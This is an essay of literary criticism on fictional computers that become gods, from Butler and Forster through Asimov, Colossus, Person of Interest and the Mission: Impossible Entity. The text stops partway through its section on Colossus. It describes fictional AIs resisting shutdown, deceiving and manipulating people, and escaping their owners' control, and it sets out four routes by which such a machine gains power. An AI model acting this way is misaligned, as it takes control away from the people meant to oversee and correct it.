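# Computers that become gods in fiction, and what the stories show about fear of AI

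## What these stories are and how they developed

The computer that becomes a god is a stock figure of science fiction. People build a machine to calculate, run a city or guard a country, and it acquires knowledge and power that people once credited only to God. The figure is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler predicted in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would rule, and in 1909 E. M. Forster wrote about people who pray to a machine. American magazine writers took up the figure in the 1930s, and filmmakers and television writers later borrowed it from them.

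The shortest complete example is Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), which is about 250 words long. Dwar Ev solders the last connection between the computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets in the universe, then throws a switch that joins them into one machine. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies at once. Dwar Ev jumps for the switch, and lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

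The builders in the story combine the computers they already have, with no plan to design a god, and the result turns out to be a different kind of thing from its parts. They ask it a question about the universe and expect a report, but it announces that there is now a god. The word "now" is important because the God of the theologians is eternal and nobody made him, whereas this one came into being seconds ago in front of an audience of trillions.

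The switch matters even more, as the joke version of the exchange shows. In the version that the novelist Michael Kurland retells in *The computer in science fiction*, some computer geniuses feed a machine all human knowledge, including religion and the occult, and ask it whether there is a god. It answers that there is now. Because the joke ends there, a listener can take the reply as a boast or a malfunction, and somebody could presumably still pull the plug. Brown's story continues for three more sentences, after which it hardly matters whether the machine's claim is theologically true, because nobody can act on the belief that it is false.

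From here on, *machine god* means an artificial computing system in a story that gains some or all of the powers traditionally ascribed to God, so that people cannot overrule it. The definition excludes machines with astonishing powers that people can still switch off, and uncontrollable machines that are no more powerful than a runaway train.

### Four attributes to test for

Theologians have long described God by a short list of properties, which also works quite well as a set of tests for machines. Randall Reed, a scholar of religion at Appalachian State University, has used it this way. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) reports that Reed reduces God to three characteristics that often map easily onto ideas of superintelligence: omniscience (knowing everything), omnipotence (being able to do anything) and omnipresence (being everywhere). A superintelligence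 is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

Reed raises omnibenevolence (being wholly good) as a separate question. None of the other attributes implies it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that a machine could do great damage by carrying out its instructions in a way its makers never foresaw. Singler adds Bostrom's thesis that a mind can combine any degree of intelligence with any degree of goodness.

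Brown's machine fits most of these *divine attributes* well. It combines the knowledge of all the galaxies, though this is only the sum of what the separate machines knew, and they may all have missed something. It has a part of itself on every populated planet. The reader has to infer its power from a single act, a lightning strike. The act is well chosen because nobody in the story has given the computers control of the weather, and lightning is the traditional weapon of Zeus. The only evidence about the machine's goodness is that it strikes a man down.

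The list is biased toward the single God of the western monotheisms. In the Twitter posts Singler studied, people called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", and some thanked "algorithm gods" in the plural, often as a joke. Reed (2018) argues in *A New Patheon* that both films and thinkers mostly portray AI as one wrathful, punishing, anti-human god out of Christian apocalypse. He contrasts them with Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which he sees a pantheon. The Greek gods were neither all-knowing nor reliably good, yet people still called them gods, which is a reason to count a machine as a god even if it has only some of the attributes.

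Worship is not on the list because it is something people do and tells us little about what they worship. In his essay *Gaps in Our Understanding*, Reed suggests that people readily use religious language about anything that has power over their lives and acts in ways they cannot explain. His examples are the Uber driver and the YouTuber, whose income depends on software that neither can inspect. If he is right, people can worship a machine that has very few of the qualities of a god.

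### Where the boundary runs

Some familiar figures look like machine gods and are better left out.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", is about artificial servants who rise up against their masters. Stories about made servants are much older, and the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* traces them back to the golden handmaidens of Hephaestus in the *Iliad*. Čapek's robots are dangerous in the way any army is. Each robot is in one place and can do roughly what a strong person can, and people can fight them. The danger is different when a single mind directs all the bodies. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), a distant central brain runs every robot, and the robots keep people from harm but let them do very little.

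The golem of Prague is harder to place, because God is already in the story. Kurland retells the legend of Rabbi Judah Loew, who shaped a being out of clay and animated it by placing in its mouth a parchment with the secret name of God. Kurland lists the three kinds of intelligence in the Kabbalah as knowledge, wisdom and judgment, and the golem had only knowledge. When the rabbi's wife told it to fill two water kegs and forgot to tell it when to stop, it kept fetching water. Programmers have long liked this story about literal obedience. But the golem is a defective tool rather than a god, because its power comes from a God who already exists and the person who animated it commands it.

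An alien whom people mistake for a god may have impressive enough powers, but nobody made it, so its story can't show builders losing control of what they built. Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* (2006) is harder to classify. Aliens unfold a single proton, inscribe the circuits of a supercomputer on it and fold it up again, and humans can neither hide from the result nor stop it. It is certainly a computing system that someone made, but it obeys its makers, who can overrule it whenever they like, so it is their weapon.

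The most common near miss is the wise or powerful computer that people can still switch off. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it. Robert Heinlein had posed a subtler version of the problem in *Beyond This Horizon* (1942), where a computer manages the economy and a character asks what would happen if he took an axe to it. Kurland quotes the answer, which is a run of panics and booms, possibly even war. The machine has no defences, but nobody sane would attack it. The definition does not settle whether people "can" overrule a machine when the consequences would be so severe. This report excludes Heinlein's computer because it has no aims of its own and its keepers can adjust it, but it is a borderline case.

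The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry *Computers* separates computers that evolve to become literally godlike, including Brown's, from huge computers "with delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". The distinction matters to a critic, but the people living under such a machine cannot tell which kind it is, so this report includes both.

### Before the computer

The fictional god tends to look like the most impressive machinery of its own decade. In Butler's case that was steam.

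H. Bruce Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) starts the history of fictional computers with Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where an inventor has built a gigantic Engine that is supposed to let the most ignorant person write books on law, mathematics and theology. Swift was mocking scholarly projects, and his Engine has no power over anybody.

On 13 June 1863 *The Press* of Christchurch printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". It applies Charles Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to levers, watches and steamships. Butler argues that machines are developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people help them every day by giving them more power and more self-regulation. He predicts that humans will in time become the inferior race, and will be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. He expects this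 to be fairly comfortable. The machines will have no envy, greed or guilty conscience, and they will treat people kindly because they need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. He then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, it proves that their servitude has already begun.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, since in the same letter he looks forward to the courtship of steam engines. But he ends by arguing, ninety-one years before Brown wrote about the switch, that by the time anybody wants to turn the machines off, people will depend on them too much to do it.

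Butler developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a later preface he recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The chapters called *The Book of the Machines* present a treatise by a professor in an invented country. The professor argues that consciousness once arose on a planet that had looked like a cooling cinder, so it may arise again in some new form. He fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and he wants this change checked "while we can still check it". He also doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense. His readers are convinced and destroy all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after several compromises. They also treat further invention in law as a case of typhus.

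Neither text contains a machine god in the full sense, because Butler imagines a kingdom of machines evolving side by side rather than a single ruling system like the one Forster later described.

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, published in November 1909, is set underground. People live alone in cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, a lecturer, is content. Her son Kuno has gone to the surface without permission and seen people living there, which everyone else thinks is impossible. At the start Vashti believes the Machine has ended religion and superstition, but over the following years religion returns and people worship the Machine.

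In Forster's story, open worship of the Machine begins when people who have worshipped it in private start to talk. They confess that they feel peace when they handle the Book of the Machine, its instruction manual, and pleasure when they repeat numerals from it that mean nothing to them. They begin to call the Machine "omnipotent, eternal", and the phrase is soon printed on the first page of the Book. Everyone avoids the word "religion", and the Machine is still in theory a human tool, but nearly everyone prays to it or to a favourite part of it. One person prays to the blue plates that show other people's faces, another to the lifts, and each asks that part to intercede with the whole Machine. Anyone who will not accept a minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface and, as far as the faithful know, death.

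The Machine then slowly breaks down. Gasping sounds spoil the music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises repairs, and after a while they stop noticing the faults. One night, beds all over the world fail to appear, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. A famous lecturer praises the Machine's past kindness and urges patience. Light and air deteriorate, the communication system fails, and crowds die in the dark tunnels, including Vashti and Kuno. Before he dies, Kuno places his hope in the people on the surface.

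The Machine may not belong in this category. The University of Chicago Divinity School's essay *Deus ex Machina* points out that it is not sentient, unlike the divine computers of the mid-century, and that nobody is forced to worship it. The Central Committee that administers the Machine gives way to what its citizens want. The Machine itself computes rather little and has no desires. It still passes the test of control, because people no longer know how it works and so cannot overrule it. Over the generations, each technician has learned his own portion of the works better and his neighbour's worse, until nobody alive understands the whole. The Machine is also the only machine god discussed here whose divinity is simply an error. Its worshippers believe it is all-powerful and eternal, and the plot shows that it is neither.

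The Cambridge group that studies stories about AI finds that many of them are about people failing to control a tool, either because they cannot master it or because it acquires a will of its own and turns against them. Forster wrote the first kind of story and Brown the second, and writers have kept mixing the two.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that artificial brains in the American pulp magazines tended to go mad and attack their creators, in stories such as Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926). John W. Campbell's "The Machine", published in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, is odder. A race on a planet of Sirius builds a thinking machine and sets it to be as helpful as possible. It improves itself, absorbs the other machines and takes over all work. In the passages Kurland quotes, it grants whatever the race demands for nearly 21,000 years, and only in the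 last 78 years does it develop enough to see the value of punishment and refusal. By then nobody understands it. When it refuses requests, they call it God and sacrifice young women to make it start up again. It leaves the planet to force them to look after themselves. The Machine tells this history to the people of Earth, whom it is about to leave for the same reason.

As in Forster's story, the people in Campbell's depend on the Machine and have lost knowledge, but Campbell's Machine is aware of the problem and resigns.

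### Mainframes and missiles

The University of Chicago essay dates the omniscient digital deities from the 1950s onward and links them to Campbell, who had by then become editor of the magazine *Astounding* and pushed his writers towards history on a cosmic scale. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in 1942, mathematicians forecast the course of a galactic civilisation from masses of data. When a world is too large for any human mind to grasp, anything that can take in all the data starts to resemble a god.

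This explains the size of the new gods better than it explains the idea of a machine as a god. Campbell's own characters had called a machine God, and sacrificed to it, seven years before the first *Foundation* story. Campbell's Machine is godlike because it provides for people, but stories in the 1950s made information the source of divinity. Brown's computer is godlike because of what it knows, and so is the one in Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), which people keep asking how to stop the universe from running down.

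The hardware dates these stories. In 1942 Heinlein gave his economic computer cams and levers. Two years later Paul MacNamara imagined an adding machine more than five storeys high, with a running total some sixty figures long. Brown's universal mind has a control panel miles long, and Brown notes that it answers without the click of a relay. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that writers liked to make their computers as big as buildings, cities or planets, and that most of those whose interest in the subject began with ENIAC, the American electronic computer of the 1940s, failed to foresee the microprocessor. John Wyndham still had programs on punched cards in the year 2044. Butler came closer in 1863, with less evidence, when he remarked that machines have often shrunk as they advanced and gave the example of the watch, which developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth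 century.

The giant mainframe, one central computer that filled a room and served a whole institution, was a practical model for a single god. It stood in one place, technicians attended it like priests, and everyone else submitted questions and waited.

In the 1960s, writers began giving the machine weapons. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer controls nuclear missiles, and the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has grown out of the machines that ran a world war. Martin Caidin made the comparison to a god explicit in the title of his 1968 novel, *The God Machine*. In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), by contrast, a spaceship's crew makes its computer conscious and survives to hear its demands.

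The missiles made the computer's power more plausible than it was in Brown's story. Readers will accept a miraculous bolt of lightning in a 250-word story, but a novel needs a better account of how a computer comes to have power over people. Nuclear command provides one, since the military has strong reasons to want a system that reacts faster than people do and that no saboteur can shut down. The builders of Colossus deliberately remove the off-switch for security.

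### Networks, Powers and feeds

In the 1980s, writers began to move the godlike computer out of a single machine and into networks. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, set his novella *True Names* (1981) inside a computer network, and William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) began what the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls a new trend in sentient software. A computer could now be everywhere through telephone lines, without the ninety-six billion planets in Brown's story, and it was much less clear what anyone would switch off to stop it.

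Writers modeled the look of their fictional computers on the machines of their day, but they sometimes anticipated the structure of later ones. Brown's machine is already a network, despite its control panel. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone system comes alive. Will F. Jenkins, better known as Murray Leinster, described linked home computers with screens and keyboards as early as 1946, in "A Logic Named Joe."

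Vinge then had difficulty writing gods as characters. He had come to think that the creation of superhuman intelligence would end the human era, and that what followed would make no sense to anyone living before it. This made it hard for him to write novels about the future. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), a review of his best-known novel, explains how he avoided the problem. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), his characters are in suspended animation during the change. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he altered the laws of physics.

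In that novel, some unknown being or force has divided the galaxy into zones that each allow a different level of technology, as *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the prequel, explains. In the Slow Zone, where Earth lies, nothing travels faster than light and true artificial intelligence is physically impossible. In the Beyond, ships outrun light and machines can match a human mind. The Transcend, further out, is home to intelligences far above the human level, which Kirkus Reviews' *A Fire Upon the Deep* described on publication as "godlike Powers". Many races of the Beyond hope to become Powers themselves. One human colony looks for a path to the Transcend by experimenting with ancient technology, as Publishers Weekly's *A Fire Upon the Deep* summarised it, and wakes the Blight, a malign artificial intelligence that had lain dormant for billions of years. The Blight spreads across the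 galaxy. A single family escapes the disaster, possibly with a countermeasure aboard their ship.

The zones allow human characters and gods to appear in the same book. They also limit where a god has power. Brown's machine has power everywhere, whereas a Power is overwhelming in the Transcend but would be powerless on Earth. There are also many Powers, and they can kill one another. Since whole races aspire to become Powers, it is harder to distinguish a god that somebody made from a god that somebody became. The Blight is an artificial intelligence and clearly belongs among the computer gods, but some other Powers may not.

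Since about 2010, these stories have modeled their computers on the services people use on their phones. Samantha in *Her* is an operating system that a lonely man buys for company. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes her leaving him at the end for a non-material existence with other AIs. The title character of the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023) is an app that rewards its users for completing tasks in the real world. *Faith and AI on Film*, in Christian Scholar's Review, describes the app as virtually omniscient, omnipresent and omnipotent, and as dominating the lives of most of humanity. Its power comes from the very large number of people who do what their phones suggest, rather than from missiles, so it is closer to Forster's Machine than to the computers in 1960s stories.

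The villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, released in 2023 and 2025, is closer to a surveillance system that its owners no longer control. The Entity has spread through the world's networks and can falsify whatever it finds there. *Who's Afraid of the Anti-God?* (2025), an essay in the journal Kritik Bakış, describes a scene in which thousands of government workers in one enormous room use old typewriters to copy digital files onto paper. The Entity's omniscience is limited to what is online, but that includes nearly all the information a modern state holds.

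### Thirteen stories side by side

The table leaves out the near misses above and gives each machine only the attributes that it shows in the plot.

| Work | Kind of machine | Attributes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Worldwide life support and communications | Presence; power mostly in its worshippers' belief | It breaks down and the people inside die |
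| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | Self-improving universal servant | Power, goodness | It leaves, for people's own good |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Robots under one central brain | Presence, power, good intentions | The robots stay in charge |
| Brown, "Answer" (1954) | All computers joined together | Knowledge, presence, power | It fuses its own switch shut |
| Asimov, "The Last Question" (1956) | Mainframe and its successors | Knowledge, presence, finally power | It starts creation again |
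| Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | Nuclear defence computer | Power, fast-growing knowledge | It stays in command |
| Herbert, *Destination: Void* (1966) | Ship's computer made conscious | Power | It demands worship |
| Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Merged war computers | Power over its captives | It keeps one victim alive |
| Gibson, *Neuromancer* (1984) | Two AIs in a network | Presence | They merge and become the network |
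| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Ancient AI, the Blight | Knowledge and power, in the upper zones only | The countermeasure extends the Slow Zone over it |
| Jonze, *Her* (2013) | Commercial operating system | Knowledge, presence | It leaves with other AIs |
| *Mrs. Davis* (2023) | Task-setting app | Knowledge, presence, power | It shuts itself down, under a bargain with a nun |
| *Mission: Impossible*, last two films (2023, 2025) | Escaped algorithm, the Entity | Knowledge and presence, in anything digital | The heroes trap it in a storage device |

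Seven of the thirteen stories, all dating from between 1947 and 1984, end with the machine still in place. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the list is a selection of well-known works, nearly all of them American or British, and a different selection would change the numbers. The definition also skews the count, because it excludes HAL and every other machine that someone disconnects.

Of the other machines, two leave of their own accord and one falls apart from neglect. Mrs. Davis goes because it agreed to, and a device far older than the human race stops the Blight. People beat the machine by their own efforts only in the *Mission: Impossible* films.

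## The computer that knows everything

Writers who make a computer omniscient usually give it four separate abilities and let the reader treat them as one. The computer has records of everything that has happened, watches people as they act, predicts what they will do next, and understands why things happen well enough to solve problems that nobody has solved before.

In ordinary life, people and institutions often have some of these abilities without the others. A land registry keeps records but doesn't watch anyone, and a lifeguard does the reverse. Sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Isaac Newton explained them. Geologists know why a fault slips but can't predict the day it will. A fictional computer could likewise have any one of these abilities without the rest, and people would have different reasons to fear it depending on which one it had.

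### One question, asked six times

Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) distinguishes sharply between records and understanding. Over ten trillion years, people ask a computer six times whether anything can reverse the increase of entropy, which measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never falls, so the stars must eventually burn out.

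In May 2061, the giant computer Multivac has worked out how to run the whole Earth on sunlight, and two of its attendants, Adell and Lupov, slip away from the celebrations with a bottle. Adell says people now have energy for ever. Lupov objects that ten billion years is not for ever. They bet five dollars on it, and Adell asks Multivac, for the first time in the story, how the net entropy of the universe can be massively decreased. The machine stops clicking for a while, then prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". By morning both men have forgotten the incident.

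The next to ask is Jerrodd, who is travelling to a new planet with his family. His small daughters cry when they hear that stars run down, so he asks the ship's computer and gets the same reply. He tells the girls that the computer will take care of everything, and destroys the printout. About twenty thousand years after people first harnessed the sun, two immortal officials worry that humanity will fill the galaxy within five years, and one of them asks the Galactic AC ("automatic computer"). The fourth to ask is a mind that wanders between galaxies while its body stays on a planet. The fifth is Man, a single mind formed from all human minds. The Cosmic AC tells Man that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years and still doesn't have enough. When only the remains of one star are left, the last part of Man asks once more before it fuses with the computer.

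Then matter, energy, space and time end, but AC survives in hyperspace. It has answered every other question and has no data left to collect, yet it still does not know how to reverse entropy. It spends what Asimov calls a "timeless interval" putting all the data together in every possible relationship, and finally learns how. Nobody is left to tell, so AC answers by demonstration, with the words "Let there be light!"

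Unlike the machine in Brown's "Answer", AC never claims to be a god, and it refuses six times to guess. Jerrodd, who wants his daughters to go to bed, is the only character who misreports what the computer knows.

People know less about the computer as it learns more. Adell and Lupov have a vague notion of Multivac's general plan. Jerrodd hardly knows what the metal rod along his ceiling is. By the fourth episode, each Universal AC designs its own successor, and no human has had a part in the work for a very long time. Forster's characters die because of this kind of ignorance. Asimov's characters are not harmed by it, but only because AC happens to mean well, which none of them could have checked.

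The story's weak point is the idea that enough data will answer any question. The Cosmic AC tells Man that no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances, but some problems are. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop running, and more data would not help. Reversing entropy may be similarly impossible. If physical law forbids it, a complete record of the universe would only confirm that it can't be done.

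The story also assumes that the data are sound. Asimov made fun of that assumption in a later Multivac story, "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), in which three leaders meet after a victory that everybody credits to the computer. The first admits that he doctored the data going in, the second that he altered the results, and the third that he made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

### The computer with a file on everyone

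In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), the computer Multivac fills Washington as far as the suburbs and keeps a file on each of four billion people. At eighteen, citizens take over from their parents the duty of reporting to it every year, including their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. Lying is pointless because a false answer will not fit the pattern of the true ones. Every day Multivac predicts what people will do the next day and sends officials a list of likely crimes so that they can prevent them. One character remembers a bank employee who was thinking of taking fifty thousand dollars but left the money alone after someone telephoned and told him to.

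In return for their privacy, people can walk into a Multivac station and ask whatever they like, and the computer adds each question to its record of the person who asked. Search engine users make a similar exchange. Students try to stump Multivac with Bertrand Russell's paradox about the class of all classes, and Asimov says only that the computer can handle it.

Bernard Gulliman, the politician in charge of crime prevention, wants to be the first to finish his term without a single murder on Earth. His co-ordinator, Ali Othman, is hiding from him Multivac's prediction of a worse crime. Multivac has linked the crime to Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore, with a probability of 12.3 percent. Othman puts Manners under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 percent. He has Manners taken into custody and it reaches 22.4 percent, although the interrogators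 find no sign of a crime. Then Othman remembers that Multivac files children under their fathers until they turn eighteen. Manners has a sixteen-year-old son, Ben. Othman orders a search for the boy, and within minutes the probability drops to 19.6 percent.

By then Ben has gone to a Multivac station to ask how he can help his father. The computer has directed him into its own interior and told him to push down a small lever when a red light shows. Officers seize him just in time. The lever would have burned out so many circuits that repairs would have taken a month, and Gulliman believes that the government and the economy would have collapsed. Multivac had planned all of it. It chose the family because Ben looks like a messenger who works in the building, and it accused the father so that the son would come for help. Othman types in a question that nobody has ever asked the machine, what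 it wants more than anything else, and it answers, "I want to die."

Forecasts in this story change what they forecast. Normally that is their purpose, since officials act on a warning and the probability falls. In the Manners case, each official step pushes Ben closer to the lever, so the probability rises, and Othman ends up using it to guide him, as in a game of hot and cold. Multivac would have done better to say nothing. But although it knows everyone else's secrets, it can't keep its own, because its instructions force it to report the danger to itself and to file the answer it gave Ben.

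Othman explains that people have loaded their troubles onto Multivac for fifty years and it is tired. Despite all its knowledge, it is not free to refuse a question or to leave, as Campbell's Machine did. Multivac sends a boy to reach its switch and men stop him, the reverse of "Answer", in which the machine stops a man from reaching the switch. Like Heinlein's economic computer, Multivac is a borderline machine god, but it has an aim of its own, and Othman expects it to learn to deceive and eventually succeed.

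### How many innocent people a good test accuses

Ben's brother tells the family that Multivac doesn't make mistakes. A computer that predicts murders would have to be almost that accurate to be of much use.

Suppose that a city of 10 million people contains 100 would-be murderers, and that a test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, for the guilty and the innocent alike. It flags nearly all of the 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 people. The police receive some 10,100 names, and the chance that any one of them belongs to a would-be murderer is

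100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

The test is as accurate as its makers claimed, but the base rate of would-be murderers is low. There is only about one for every 100,000 innocent people, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces far more names than there are murderers. For half the names on the list to be right, the test could accuse only one innocent person in 100,000. A second test of the same quality would cut the 10,000 innocent people on the list to about 10, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two tests that read the same files will probably make many of the same mistakes.

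Asimov handles base rates better than most writers. Multivac gives a probability with each name, and a properly calibrated probability already takes the base rate into account. Gulliman also accepts that some crimes will happen anyway. He expects about 30% of at least 2,000 listed wife-beatings to go ahead, which is some 600 in a day. The list of murders is so short that it is hard to believe. On the morning the story opens, Multivac lists two potential murders for the whole Earth. A test that was right 99.9% of the time would have flagged about four million innocent people.

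Prevention also makes mistakes harder to find. If officers visit a man and he then kills nobody, they may have stopped a murder or bothered somebody harmless, and the record will look the same. Gulliman, who has voters to consider, can count both as successes.

### Two machines that watch

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016) mostly avoids the problem by making its computer right. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds the Machine for the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors electronic communications and surveillance cameras to find terrorists. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to prevent them.

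The Machine gives the two men only a Social Security number. They don't know whether it belongs to the killer or the victim, or what is about to happen. The Machine watches and predicts, but the men have to work out the rest, usually by following somebody around New York for most of an episode. This is a good way to generate plots, but it is also a safeguard, since an agency that receives only numbers cannot browse the lives of its opponents. Finch also built the Machine to wipe its memory every night, so that it watches everybody without building an archive. The Machine gets around this by setting up a company whose staff retype its memories from printouts.

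Its rival, Samaritan, began as a separate project at the US National Security Agency and has none of these restrictions. Its operators can point it at particular people, and it will remove those it considers disruptive before they have done anything. In the fourth season, the two machines argue through human proxies about whether people are better off with free will or firm guidance. In the final season, Finch releases a virus that he expects to destroy both machines. Only the Machine survives, by restoring itself from a satellite.

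Both computers can see nearly everything, but their makers differ in how much information they let out. The writers are a little too kind to Finch about this. The Machine becomes sentient, secretly moves itself to a place where its owners cannot interfere with it, and by the third season is directing his team. His restrictions have failed, and viewers mind less than they might because the Machine is on the right side. The writers knew they were making a god, and they titled three of the season finales "God Mode", "Deus Ex Machina" and "YHWH", the Hebrew name of God.

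Early in the last season, after a reboot, the Machine issues the numbers of people who pose no threat. The characters treat this as a malfunction, but by the arithmetic above, most of the numbers from a very accurate system that was working properly would also belong to harmless people.

### The Entity

Like Multivac and the Machine, the Entity in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) learns about the world, but unlike them, it also controls what other people can find out. It began as a cyberweapon meant to sabotage a new Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. It went rogue and escaped into the world's networks, where it can reach defence, intelligence and financial systems. The great powers want to own it, so they hunt for a two-piece key to the chamber in the sunken submarine that holds its source code. Ethan Hunt, the hero, wants to destroy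 the Entity.

The Entity predicts what individual people will do. It warns Gabriel, its human agent, that his assassin Paris will betray him because Hunt has spared her life. Gabriel tries to kill her, but she survives long enough to pull Hunt out of a falling train and tell him where the key belongs. No one can know whether she would have changed sides if Gabriel had left her alone. Unlike Othman, who acts on a forecast to make it false, Gabriel may well have made this one true by acting on it, as people do in Greek tragedy.

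In Venice the Entity breaks into the team's communications, imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague Benji and sends Hunt into a fight while Gabriel kills one of Hunt's friends elsewhere. The Entity can predict a man more easily than Multivac, which needs a lifetime of confessions to guess what he will do with what he knows, because it can choose what he knows and so has much less to guess.

The Entity's power depends on people getting their information through a network. In the second film it is taking over the world's nuclear weapons and wants access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it can survive the war. Hunt needs the position of the wreck, which a former CIA analyst exiled to an island in the Bering Sea happens to have memorised. His team then traps the Entity by fooling it into entering a storage drive that it takes for the bunker. This is a surprising mistake for a machine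 so good at deceiving others, and it is hard to see how the film could have ended without it.

### What people stand to lose

Records and surveillance threaten people with exposure, which can hurt them even if the machine never acts on what it has learned. In *All the Troubles of the World*, a clerk at the Multivac station reflects that people have nowhere left inside themselves to hide a thought. They seem to have got used to it. Joseph Manners's wife has told Multivac her secrets for years, but when guards surround the house, where the neighbours can see them, she complains that they are ruining the family's standing in the community.

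Being predictable is worse for her husband. He swears that he is planning no crime, and his elder son suggests that it may be something subconscious. His family now trusts a computer more than it trusts him about his own mind. Theologians have long asked whether people can act differently if God already knows what they will do. A common reply, which goes back at least to Augustine, is that knowing about an act in advance does not force anybody to commit it. The reply is little comfort to Manners, because Multivac passes its knowledge on to officers who drag him out of his house.

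The computer's understanding is the one ability that hardly frightens anyone in these stories. The people in *The Last Question* keep asking for more of it, and they lose their bodies and their separate minds to the computer without complaint.

Manners knows that he is innocent, but the Entity's victims cannot be sure even of that, because it corrupts the evidence they would use to check. At the start of the 2023 film, the crew of the *Sevastopol* see an enemy submarine on their sonar and fire a torpedo at it. The submarine, which never existed, vanishes from the screen, and their own torpedo turns round and sinks them.

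## The computer that can do anything

Multivac knows the secrets of four billion people, but it needs a boy to push down a small lever. However much a computer knows, it still needs some way to act physically. Stories about machine gods often skip over this difficulty, some in a single sentence. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", first published in the magazine If (1967), a survivor explains that a military computer woke up one day, linked itself to its rivals and killed nearly everyone on Earth. He has told this story a thousand times, but he can't explain any more than that.

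### Four routes from thinking to power

Writers who do explain the step use four routes, and they often combine them.

The simplest way for a machine to gain power is for people to hand over what it needs. According to Kurland, Mike, the computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), runs the Moon's telephones, the air, water and sewage of several lunar cities, many payrolls, and a giant catapult that ships grain to Earth. When Mike joins a revolution, the rebels load the catapult with rocks, which hit Earth like atomic bombs. The Moon's government never meant to give its computer a weapon. In Forster's story, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School essay, people even insist on giving up the respirators they need to visit the surface.

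A fictional computer can also gain power by taking over the systems it is connected to. In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", the newly conscious telephone network behaves like an infant with everything it can reach. But a connection only carries messages, and the system at the other end doesn't have to obey them. The writer has to suppose either that the other systems take orders from anyone or that the machine can break into them, as the Entity does.

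The machine can also work through people, by persuading, paying or threatening them. In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an AI called Wintermute recruits a hacker whose former employers have damaged his nervous system so that he can't work. Wintermute's front man pays for the repair, but also has sacs of toxin put into the hacker's arteries. The toxin will undo the repair unless he finishes the job in time. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), computers falsify the forecasts that governments rely on, and people do what the computers want, believing it was their own idea. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that Pohl does not treat this secret takeover as necessarily a bad thing.

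Finally, the machine may learn to alter matter or physical law. Asimov's AC does so when it restarts creation, and so does the computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which gains control of physics. This route is the most spectacular and the least explained, because the writer would have to invent the physics. Clarke avoided the problem in "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953) by leaving the power to God. Monks use a computer only to print every name of God, and the stars go out as it finishes.

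### How Colossus takes over

D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, worked out more carefully than most writers how a computer could come to rule. In his novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer then threatens to use them unless people obey it.

Charles Forbin has built Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, to control America's nuclear missiles. He has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the broadcast in which the President tells the world that since eight o'clock that morning its defence "has been the responsibility of a machine". The review also quotes the line "no human being can touch Colossus", which describes the feature that causes all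 the later trouble. In the film the computer has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

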